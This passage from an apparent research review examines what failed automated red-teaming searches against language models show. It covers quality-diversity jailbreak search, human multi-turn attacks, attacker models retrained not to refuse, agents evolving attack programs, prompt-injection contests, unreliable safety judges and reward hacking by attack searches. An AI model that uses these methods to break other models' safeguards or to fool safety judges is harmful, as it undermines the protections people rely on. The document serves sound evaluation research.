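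For comparison, they ran six automated attacks that each send a single message. Four use only the target model's outputs, and one of these, AutoDAN, evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. The other two also use the model's weights, which the human testers couldn't see. None of the six keeps a quality-diversity archive. The table gives the share of the 240 requests for which an attack worked.

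| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (quoted) | 0% (quoted) | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks themselves on three defences, and people beat all six combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. CYGNET is a closed product, so they quoted its automated scores from the paper that introduced it, which covered only three of the six attacks.

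Automated attacks also gave the wrong order for two of the defences. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, so a buyer comparing those scores would probably have chosen it, but human testers broke it more often, on 70.4% of requests compared with 51.7% for RR. This evidence is weaker than the rest because CYGNET's original tests may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Successful human attacks on CYGNET also took slightly longer on average, at 16.5 minutes compared with 13.9 for RR.

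The study does not establish how much of the gap between human and automated attacks is due to conversation. About 92% of the successful human attacks on the HarmBench requests took more than one message. One common tactic was to ask a series of seemingly harmless questions that together amounted to the forbidden request. An archive of single prompts cannot hold such an attack. But people who are free to use several messages may do so even when one would have worked, and these testers also brought experience, patience and their own ideas. Li and colleagues warn against treating the study as a direct comparison of people and programs. They suggest restricting human testers to a single message, which would help separate the effect of conversation from the effect of skill.

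A few automated attack programs already held conversations in 2024, including Crescendo, which Li and colleagues left out because its code was not yet available. Their results therefore don't show that people are better than programs at attacking through conversation. Testing this would require running a conversational program against the same four defences with the same 240 requests. Quality-diversity search has been slower to adopt multi-turn attacks, which Wang and colleagues still list as future work in a revised paper that cites work from 2026.

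### What a coverage statement should name

One remedy is to add axes, but the grid soon becomes too big. Adding two conversation lengths, five languages and three ways of delivering the attack would turn Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells into 3,000. A run of 32,000 candidates would then average about 11 per cell instead of 320. Most testers will have to hold some of these features fixed, and the percentage of cells filled means little unless they report which ones.

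Researchers should state how many turns the attacker could take, and whether it could go back after a refusal and try a different reply. Some of Li and colleagues' testers did this because one refusal could spoil the rest of a conversation. Language matters for the human study too. All of its testers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so it may have missed attacks that a speaker of another language would have thought of.

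Input channels are the routes an attack can take to reach the model. A search limited to chat messages has not tested images, uploaded files or web pages, and most prompt injections arrive in material like this. The statement should also list the tools the target could use during the test, because an agent with an email account can send harmful text that a chatbot without tools could only write. Li and colleagues point out that models connected to browsers and terminals will read more code and symbols, while most safety tests use ordinary conversation.

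Finally, the statement should list the goals in the same detail as the search pursued them. Samvelyan and colleagues say their open-ended method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour, such as a fake news article about a particular public figure. If such a search has no success under "fraud and scams", the target has resisted the fraud requests the attacker model happened to write, which may not include the one a real fraudster would make.

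## What the attacker model can think of

The grid sets out which kinds of attack a search should try, but the attacker model has to write the attacks. What it tends to write can limit the search as much as the choice of axes does.

### Common ideas and rare ones

The MAP-Elites program for designing robots changes a design at random, so given enough time it could try almost anything. A language model's changes are much less varied, because it writes one token at a time, choosing each using probabilities it learned in training. If it is prompted to make a request more persuasive, it will mostly write the kinds of persuasion that were common in its training data, and will tend to repeat them in the next iteration. These token probabilities are the attacker model's prior, which is different from a tester's prior probability that a weakness exists.

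Suppose a target has one weakness, and a fraction p of the attacker model's candidates contain the idea that exploits it. If the candidates are independent, a run of N candidates misses the idea with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The lower of the two figures for Rainbow Teaming is 32,000 candidates. In a run of that length, an idea that turns up once in a thousand candidates is practically certain to appear, while one that turns up once in a million has about a 3% chance. Doubling the length of the run raises that chance to only 6%.

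Sampling settings can prevent an attacker model from ever producing some ideas. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) restricts its attacker models to the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 90%. Settings like this are common because they keep the text coherent, but they reduce the probability of every other token to zero.

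Evolution helps when a rare idea breaks down into more common steps. Suppose an attack needs three changes, each of which the attacker model makes in one candidate out of a hundred. All three would appear together in about one candidate out of a million. If the archive keeps each partial version and the program always builds on the latest one, the search needs only about 300 candidates. This works only if each partial version scores better than the prompt it replaces, which it may not. In the safety experiments by Samvelyan and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming did better than both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only reworked prompts within their own cells.

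People can supply ideas too. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote example prompts by hand for each of their ten attack styles and showed them to the attacker model, so some of the variety in their archives came from the researchers. Telling the attacker model how the target's defence works can also give it ideas. An idea that is missing from the instructions and rare in the model's prior stays rare, which is one way repeated runs can share a blind spot, as they did in the Bayesian example.

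### Refusals and shared blind spots

Most capable language models have had safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues say that such models typically refuse to write attacks, which is why earlier studies tended to use lightly trained attackers such as Vicuna 13B. If a program records the attacker model's refusal as a failed attempt, the target appears to have resisted an attack that the attacker never wrote. Panfilov and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the attacker doesn't produce a usable prompt. That is fair when comparing attackers, but a tester who wants to learn about the target should count those attempts separately. Refusals are probably most frequent in the most dangerous categories, where testers most hope to see a low success rate.

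To get round this problem, Panfilov and colleagues retrained their attackers to stop refusing. Some models then began to answer the harmful requests themselves instead of writing prompts for the target, and needed further training on ordinary instructions. The retrained models kept almost all their general knowledge, but several scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower on a test of instruction following. An attacker model retrained not to refuse may therefore be somewhat worse at following the search program's instructions.

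An attacker model that is willing to write attacks can still miss the prompts its target handles badly. If the same developer trained both models on mostly the same text, the target may do badly on styles of prompt that were rare in that text, and the attacker may seldom write them. The developer may also have trained the target on attacks written by its own models, and the target would then have learned to refuse the attacks that a related model is likely to write.

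There is some evidence that related models share weaknesses. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed attacks partly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and found that they worked especially well on GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because the two models have vulnerabilities in common. But both models were targets, so the result doesn't show that an attacker overlooks weaknesses in related models. A direct test would compare the weaknesses found by equally capable attackers from inside and outside the target's model family.

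### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers on 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. The attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The targets also included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law and on which guessing would get about 11% right.

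Each attacker tried to make each target comply with 50 requests from HarmBench, using up to four published attack methods. It had up to 25 attempts per request with each method, and a method succeeded on a request if any attempt worked. The result for each attacker-target pair is the success rate of its best method.

An attacker's success rate, averaged over targets, rose almost linearly with its exam score. The strongest attacker scored 0.62. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, and fell quickly above it.

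To describe this pattern for a single target, Panfilov and colleagues convert scores and success rates to log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, the gap between them is δ = logit(a) − logit(t), and the fitted line is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\delta + b$$

The median line across targets, excluding a few that fitted badly, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. For a target that scores 0.80, the curve gives a success rate of about 9% for an attacker that scores 0.62, 31% for one that scores 0.80, and 65% for one that scores 0.90. No attacker in the study scored above 0.62, so the two higher figures assume that gaps of the same size between attacker and target have the same effect further up the scale.

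A low success rate against a capable target could also mean that the target is harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, since more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and at working out what a user intends. But they also fitted a separate line for each target, so that only the attacker varied, and on most targets the stronger attackers broke more of the requests. Those targets already had weaknesses that the weaker attackers failed to exploit because of their own limits.

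This is a problem for anyone testing the most capable model, because every other model is weaker than the target. The closest match is a copy of the target, which will probably refuse to help unless the developer retrains it, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model. A low success rate is then roughly what the curve predicts for any target that capable, whether or not its safety training is especially good. In terms of the probability argument, the same search loses detection power as the target becomes more capable.

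A failed search is more informative when the attacker is much more capable than the target. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these models had unusually heavy safety training, and note that the Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests as well. Later Llama models followed the general trend. If an attacker can break most models of a given capability but fails on one, that failure is evidence that the model is unusually hard to break.

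Exam scores are a crude measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success tracked their scores in social sciences such as psychology more closely than their scores in science and engineering, perhaps because attacking and social science both depend on understanding how people think. The differences are modest, since models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, but a tester who picks an attacker for its mathematics scores may not get the best one available. Panfilov and colleagues also grant that training a weak model specifically to attack could make it much better than you would expect from its exam score, though they add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

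They use the same curve to forecast how well human red teamers will do. They assign people an exam score of 0.898 and conclude that people will succeed less and less as models pass that level. This forecast is less reliable than the rest of the study because it treats a person as a high-scoring language model that uses one of four fixed methods, whereas people reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request.

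### The same attacker model in a different search

How well an attacker model does also depends on the search around it. PAIR, a method from 2023, gives the attacker model one forbidden request and lets it revise its prompt after each reply from the target. It runs several such attempts in parallel, without sharing results between them. Samvelyan and colleagues gave PAIR the same attacker model as Rainbow Teaming and tested both on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. By Llama Guard's ratings, 14 of PAIR's 2,000 prompts were jailbreaks, covering 11 behaviours, compared with the 66 of Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 mentioned earlier, which covered 41.

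A tester who had run only PAIR would have reported that the target resisted 89 of the 100 behaviours. Rainbow Teaming elicited at least 30 of those 89, with an attacker model no more capable than PAIR's.

The absolute numbers depend heavily on how the jailbreaks are rated. JailbreakBench's classifier accepted one jailbreak from PAIR and eight from Rainbow Teaming, spread over seven behaviours. By the same classifier, an earlier version of PAIR with a different attacker model, Mixtral, had broken four behaviours. With counts this small, it is hard to tell how much the choice of attacker matters compared with the choice of search. The budgets may also have been unequal. Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts look like a finished archive, with ten styles for each behaviour. If so, the program probably tried and discarded many more.

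Part of the advantage must come from the list of styles and the hand-written examples, which push the attacker model towards prompts it would rarely write otherwise. PAIR's prompts were more alike, with a self-BLEU of 0.74 compared with 0.51.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried PAIR on the target they had retrained on stored Rainbow Teaming attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero, while a new Rainbow Teaming search still reached 39%. PAIR apparently used the same attacker model that had written the attacks in the retraining data, so the target had already learned to refuse that model's ideas. The comparison is loose, because PAIR had to elicit specific behaviours, while Rainbow Teaming could choose its own requests within broad categories.

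The best procedure can also differ from target to target. Panfilov and colleagues gave their four methods similar numbers of queries, and the best overall was TAP, which grows a tree of prompts and prunes the weak branches. Against the more robust targets, however, Crescendo and PAP had higher success rates than TAP. Crescendo is a conversational attack, while PAP draws on a list of 40 ready-made strategies and never revises a prompt. A tester who picks a single method for its average performance may therefore pick the wrong one for a robust target.

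### Searching for programs instead of prompts

In two projects from 2026, language models write programs that generate attacks. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software unattended. Their programs search for a short string of tokens to add to a prompt. The search uses the target's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the probability of a chosen answer, so it requires access to the target's weights.

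In the main experiments, an agent starts with 33 published methods, their results, and a script that scores new methods on a fixed computing budget. It writes a variant, runs it, reads the results and tries again, about a hundred times. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks messages for harmful content, the best program Claude Opus 4.6 wrote succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Other programs, which agents had developed on unrelated models, had a 100% success rate in a prompt-injection test of Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best published method had an 82% success rate after automatic tuning.

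Such programs can find strings that no language model would think of writing, so the attacker model's prior over programs now matters much more than its prior over prompts. In *Claudini*, most of the progress came from recombining published methods and adjusting their settings. One combination went through 46 variants that differed only in their settings. When the researchers took away the library and left a single basic method, Opus 4.6's best error score rose from 0.12 to 2.12 (lower is better), although it could still search the internet. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03, and it spent most of that run adjusting the one method it had.

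*Claudini* reports no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". The best agents, Opus 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea. This suggests that attackers from different developers may share blind spots, but it may only mean that both agents started from the same library. However, two separate runs of Opus 4.6 against the OpenAI model ended with very different programs. The researchers attribute the lack of novelty partly to their own set-up, which makes the agent run a complete attack to test each idea, and they regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

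Ma and colleagues take a similar approach to attacks that need no access to the target's internals. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into runnable programs, which they call skills. An agent built on Kimi-K3 then revised single skills, combined pairs of them, or wrote new ones, and kept those that improved on their predecessors. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. That comparison favors the new versions because it uses the same requests and targets as the development runs. On new requests, a selection of the best skills the agent produced averaged 64.6% against three models not used in development, compared with 37.5% for the best of the originals.

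The most useful result for interpreting failed searches comes from a small experiment in which Ma and colleagues gave Kimi-K3 20 harmful requests and allowed it ten queries to Gemini 3.8 Flash for each. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 25% of the requests without any skills, 50% with the 47 published methods, and 75% with the evolved skills as well. So with better methods, the same attacker model succeeded on at least 10 of the 15 requests that Gemini had appeared to resist in the first test. A second agent, built on Grok-4.6, gained less, going from 30% to 50%. With 20 requests and one target, these percentages are rough, but the gain for Kimi-K3 is too large to ignore.

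It is less clear that the evolved skills contain ideas from outside the model's prior. The ten skills the agent wrote without a designated parent averaged 83.2% on the development targets. But the agent could draw on the existing library and a record of earlier failures, and Ma and colleagues observe that many of the new skills follow one broad pattern. The best three also transferred badly to Gemini 3.8 Flash, where they succeeded on 12%, 26% and 32% of the new requests, while one of the published methods reached 80% without any evolution.

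Both projects therefore help the attacker model find more kinds of attack mainly by giving it other people's ideas to build on. A failed search is better evidence of safety if it starts from a good library than if it starts from the attacker model's own ideas. It is still weak evidence that the target model can resist attacks unlike any in the library, including any that a capable attacker has kept secret.

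### Estimating what two attacker models missed

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses two attacker models have both missed.

Suppose model A finds 40 distinct weaknesses in a target and model B finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all weaknesses, its own 30 suggest a total of about 100:

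$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the models found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 weaknesses, which leaves about 42 that neither found. With an overlap of only 12, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130. The tester also has to decide what counts as a distinct weakness, since counting near-copies separately would distort all three counts.

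The calculation assumes that A's finding a weakness makes B no more likely to find it. Attacker models that learned from similar text, or started from the same library, will tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones. If shared habits had raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would drop to 50. The models would have found 46 of those between them, and the tester would conclude that only four remained. Weaknesses that neither model could ever find have no effect on the calculation. There could be a thousand of them and the estimate would still be 100. (Models with different specialities, such as different languages, would overlap too little and push the estimate too high.)

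If both searches find nothing, the method gives no estimate, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A tester could then run the same two attacker models on an older or weaker version of the target, where they do find weaknesses, and measure how much their findings overlap. A large overlap would be a reason to treat the two failed searches as little more evidence than one.

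## Whether the scorer could detect progress and success

A search can fail even when the attacker model writes a prompt that works, if the scorer rates the reply as a refusal. The scorer guides the search by rating attempts so that the program builds on the better ones, and it also counts the successes. One model may do both jobs, but Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments used a different model for each. Poor ratings can keep the search from finding an attack on a weak target, and even if the search finds one, the scorer may fail to count it.

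### When every attempt scores zero

Suppose an archive holds 100 prompts. The target refused 99 outright and partially answered the other. A change to the partially answered prompt produces a working attack one time in 20, while a change to any of the rest does so one time in 2,000.

If the scorer rates replies from 1 to 10, the partial answer scores higher than the other replies. A program that always builds on the highest-scoring prompt then has an 87% chance of finding a working attack within 40 candidates. If the scorer records only pass or fail, all 100 prompts score zero and the program has to choose prompts to build on at random. Each candidate then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so 40 candidates give a 4% chance of finding an attack. The target, the attacker model and the number of queries are the same in both cases.

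For Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary attacks on tool-using agents, the simplest scorer was the benchmark's own check of whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. They write that such a binary score gives the algorithm no way to measure progress, "essentially turning the problem into a random search". They also rejected log-probabilities, which measure how likely the target is to produce a given text. Instead, they showed the attacker model what the target had done in response to each past attempt, along with a separate critic model's rating from 1 to 10.

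Their query counts suggest how much this matters. In successful searches against GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, the median number of queries needed to find the first working injection was 58, so a pass-or-fail score would have stayed at zero for the first 57. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore does the most damage on harder targets, where a search is already more likely to fail and make the model look safe.

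Rainbow Teaming's pairwise comparisons avoid the problem, because a slightly weaker refusal can still win a cell.

### When the score points the wrong way

A graded score helps only if it rises as an attack gets closer to working. Many automated attacks measure progress by how likely the target is to begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here". Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a model that naturally agrees using different words is harder to push towards that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is.

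A small error in the set phrase can make an attack succeed much less often. Llama 2 7B begins every reply with a whitespace token that is invisible in the printed text, so reading the replies would not reveal that the phrase lacked it. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that uses the target's gradients, on 100 harmful requests, once with the token in the phrase and once without. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91% of the requests when the phrase included the token and 63% when it didn't.

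Training can also make the target unlikely to produce the set phrase without making it equally resistant to other attacks. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, held up fairly well against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts towards the same kind of phrase. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which uses an attacker model to rewrite prompts and relies much less on a set phrase. A tester who had run only AutoDAN could have mistaken R2D2's resistance to attacks scored on such a phrase for resistance to attacks in general.

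### Reward hacking

Sometimes a search raises its score without getting closer to a real attack, which researchers call reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection. An attack succeeded if it made the model output a chosen term, and the score measured how likely the model was to do so. Their attacker could write both the term and the text around it, and it soon learned that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it. This raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, so the increase gave no information about the defence.

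That attacker, which used reinforcement learning, also found real attacks on StruQ, so reward hacking did not make its search fail. Reward hacking could make another search fail, including an evolutionary one, which also keeps whatever scores best. If a useless prompt scores 9 and a promising one in the same cell scores 6, the search keeps the useless prompt and uses up its budget on that prompt's descendants. After a reviewer discards the false successes, the tester has no attacks left from a full-length run.

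Samvelyan and colleagues compared two versions of Rainbow Teaming, one that selected prompts with their pairwise judge and one that used Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that a reply was unsafe. The Llama Guard version had a higher success rate when Llama Guard evaluated the replies but a lower one when GPT-4 did, and its prompts were of poorer quality. Its scores soon reached the maximum of 1.0, after which the archive rarely changed because better attacks could not score higher. RainbowPlus and the method from Wang and colleagues also select or reward prompts by a model's estimate of harm, so they run a similar risk.

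### Missed successes and false alarms

When counting successes, a scorer can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Misses create false reassurance because they lower detection power. If a search has a 0.9 chance of producing one working attack and the scorer has a 0.5 chance of recognising it, the power is 0.45. Several working attacks would raise the power, unless the scorer consistently misclassifies the kind of reply they produce.

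False alarms usually make a target look weaker than it is. They can also cause a failed search, because some methods stop at their first apparent success. If a reviewer later rejects that success, the target seems to have resisted the request, even though the search used only part of its budget on it.

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their two raters, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, on 100 pairs of prompts and replies that four of the researchers also labelled. The humans agreed with one another 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that both were good proxies for human raters. The overall success rates were also fairly close: 70% according to the humans, 66% according to GPT-4 and 77% according to Llama Guard.

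An agreement figure combines misses and false alarms, but these numbers are enough to estimate each roughly. On average, GPT-4 disagreed with a human on 19 of the 100 replies and rated four fewer as unsafe than the human did, which implies about 11.5 misses and 7.5 false alarms. It missed about 16% of the replies that a human considered unsafe. By the same arithmetic, one human missed about 12% of what another considered unsafe. Llama Guard missed about 11%, but it falsely flagged nearly half of the replies that humans considered safe.

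Most of the attacks in that sample had worked. In a failed search, nearly every reply is a refusal, so high agreement between the judge and human raters is very weak evidence that the judge can detect a success. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that rates everything as safe agrees with a human who makes no mistakes 99% of the time, yet misses every success. Testers should therefore report the miss rate separately, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does in its tests of four safety judges.

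Judges can do much worse on specialised subjects. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that got models to help with cyberattacks, an automated judge rated every archived prompt successful on all four targets. Human experts rated 80% to 94% of them successful. The error was largest on Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, which were also the two judge models. These were the largest targets too, and with only four targets it is hard to tell whether judging their own replies contributed to the error.

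### How much judges vary

A judge that works well on one target may not work on another. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's judge defines success more strictly, so it should give lower success rates. But the size of the gap varied, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. The researchers had no human labels for these replies, so the comparison shows that at least one judge was often wrong, but not which one.

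They also re-examined a published comparison of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful requests, the automated judge rated o1 safe about 87.5% of the time and Claude about 79%, a statistically significant difference. The human ratings were 92% and 90%, and that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent gap arose because the judge raised more false alarms on one model than on the other.

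*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies that adversarial prompts had distorted and on replies from models other than those used to validate the judges. Many judges did little better than random guessing, and their accuracy depended heavily on the target model. Changing the score at which a judge calls a reply harmful did not fix the problem. A developer that tests a new model with a new attack faces much the same conditions, so a judge's accuracy on an older model is weak evidence that it will be accurate on the new one.

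The way the target generates its replies also adds noise. According to Beyer and colleagues, most tests use greedy decoding, in which the target always picks its most likely next token, whereas real chatbots usually pick partly at random. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful reply 10% of the time in normal use. A tester who samples one reply will miss the weakness 90% of the time, while a tester who samples 20 will miss it 12% of the time. But if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 20 harmless replies have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The tester can catch false alarms by reading the flagged replies, which will be few if the target is robust.

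Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that shows how a judge's misses weaken the evidence in a simpler setting, a benchmark of independent prompts. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful replies 1% or 0.5% of the time. A run of 138 prompts with no harmful reply halves the odds of the higher rate. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the observable rates drop to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the tester needs 277 prompts with no flagged reply to get the same evidence.

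Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline replies, raises the observable rate and can make a clean result more informative. This works only if models with the serious weakness give more borderline replies than models without it.

### Checking a failed search

The most direct check is for people to read some of the replies that the judge rated as failures. Testers more often read the successes. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, verified all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none just exploited the scoring. That removes false alarms but can't find missed successes. In the human competition they ran alongside the automated attacks, the automatic check sometimes failed. Human judges ruled on submissions that competitors appealed, but an automated search has no competitors to appeal a wrong rating.

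Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a judge by hand on around 100 examples for each new attack or defence. This is enough to expose a badly broken judge but not to rule out rare misses. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen failures and finds nothing harmful, the true share of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a run of 32,000 candidates, that would be more than 900 missed successes. The reviewer should also read the failures with the highest scores, where misses are most likely, and report them separately from the random sample.

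Detecting success also depends on who reads the answers. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners still wanted people to check automated judgements, but the field lacks standards for choosing those people. For example, someone without training in chemistry may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong.

A second judge can rate far more replies than a person can. It should not help guide the search, since the search may have learned to exploit the judge that does. If the success rate measured by the guiding judge rises while the rate measured by the second judge stays flat, reward hacking is a likely cause. A person can look for misses by reading every reply that either judge flags. Both judges may miss the same kinds of harmful reply, so the tester should also mix in some replies already known to be harmful. These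 should come from a version of the target without its safety training, so that their style roughly matches that of the replies the judges have to rate.

The tester should publish a plot of scores over the run. Scores that stay at the minimum throughout suggest that the search had no guidance, so its failure is little better evidence of robustness than a failure of random sampling. Scores that rise and then level off short of success are better evidence, provided the score tracks real progress. If scores are still rising at the end, the search probably stopped too soon. If they are high but nobody can confirm an attack, the search may have been reward hacking.

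Scores can stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning, the scores were uniformly low at first. Partway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. A tester who had stopped before that point would have reported a failed search. The same team's evolutionary attack usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but results varied a lot between runs, so the plot should show several.

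## How the tester's budget compares with an attacker's

A tester's search usually stops when the time or money runs out, but real attackers may carry on for much longer. Even with a good attacker model and a reliable scorer, a tester who has found nothing still needs to know what a larger search might have found. Statistical methods can estimate this, but the simplest ones assume that attempts are independent, which isn't true of an evolutionary search.

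### Zero successes in 2,000 attempts

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts, each with the same unknown probability p of working, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

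After 2,000 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 0.15%, by the statistical rule of three (3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). An attacker who made 1.8 million attempts at that rate would succeed about 2,700 times.

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a month-long public challenge to attack 22 models set up as agents with simulated tools. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Participants got every model to perform each of the 44 forbidden behaviours.

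A random sample of 2,000 of those attempts would contain about 69 successes. Against the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers, 1.47% of attempts worked, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 29 successes and almost always at least one. If a tester made 2,000 independent attempts on that model without success, the tester's attacks must have been much worse than the participants'. The 0.15% bound would be correct for the tester's attacks, but the participants' success rate was about ten times higher.

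The rule of three therefore covers only an attacker who draws attempts from the same source as the tester. The route of the attack matters too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the challenge (2025), gives success rates of 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for those hidden in material the agent read. (These figures must use a smaller denominator than the full 1.8 million attempts, since the overall rate beside them is 12.7%.)

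*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each model, the crowd's success rate stayed roughly constant as attempts increased, as the rule of three requires. A tester who drew 200 attempts from this crowd against Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

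A constant average can hide large differences between people, and Dziemian and colleagues think a few skilled participants influenced the results disproportionately. Suppose one person in 100 knows how to break a certain model. A team of ten testers has a 90% chance of including no such person, however many attempts each tester makes, while a crowd of 2,000 would include about 20. For a weakness like this, the n in the rule of three should count people instead of attempts.

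### Attempts that depend on one another

An evolutionary search has a similar problem, because most of its candidates descend from earlier ones. Suppose 2,000 candidates belong to 40 families of 50, and the target treats all members of a family alike. The tester then learns only as much as from 40 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to about 7%. In real searches, members of a family are neither fully independent nor treated exactly alike, and few testers measure how similarly the target treats them.

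The success rate also changes during the search, as it did in the attack on Data Sentinel, because selection is meant to make later candidates better than earlier ones. So a bound on the average rate so far does not limit the rate in the next thousand attempts.

Complete runs with different random seeds are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. After ten failed runs, the probability that a run succeeds could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who repeated the ten runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. More generally, a tester who has failed n times can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that another n attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

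### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have long had a version of this problem. They use fuzzers, programs that feed many machine-generated inputs to other software to see what makes it crash. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk was acceptable. The individual security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

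*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods from ecologists who survey rainforest insects. Each test input is like a caught insect, and the program's response to that input, such as the path it takes through the code, is like the insect's species. The number of species caught exactly once helps show how complete the survey is. If the survey keeps finding new species, there are probably many more to find, whereas if every recent catch belongs to a familiar species, the survey is nearly complete.

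The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tries, the probability that the next try produces a new kind is roughly

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to the Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Suppose a red team sorts 2,000 failed attempts by technique and finds 40 techniques that occur once each. Dividing 40 by 2,000 gives an estimated 2% chance that the next attempt will use a technique the search hasn't tried.

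Böhme counts a crash as a new kind of behaviour even if the input follows a familiar path. Until a crash has occurred, the next input can't be more likely to cause one than to do something new. By the same reasoning, 2% is an estimated upper limit on the probability that the next attack succeeds.

This limit is looser than the 0.15% from the rule of three. The gap is larger in Böhme's own example, in which a fuzzer called AFL ran for 12 hours on an image-processing library without causing a crash. AFL generated 63.6 million inputs and exercised 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimate of 7 in a million, compared with about 0.05 in a million from the rule of three.

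It is still worth calculating f₁/n because it uses information the rule of three ignores. An adaptive search can build better attacks from a new kind it finds, so a search that still finds many new kinds may be about to improve. After 24 hours, AFL's estimate had dropped to 8 in 10 million, suggesting that continuing the run would find little new.

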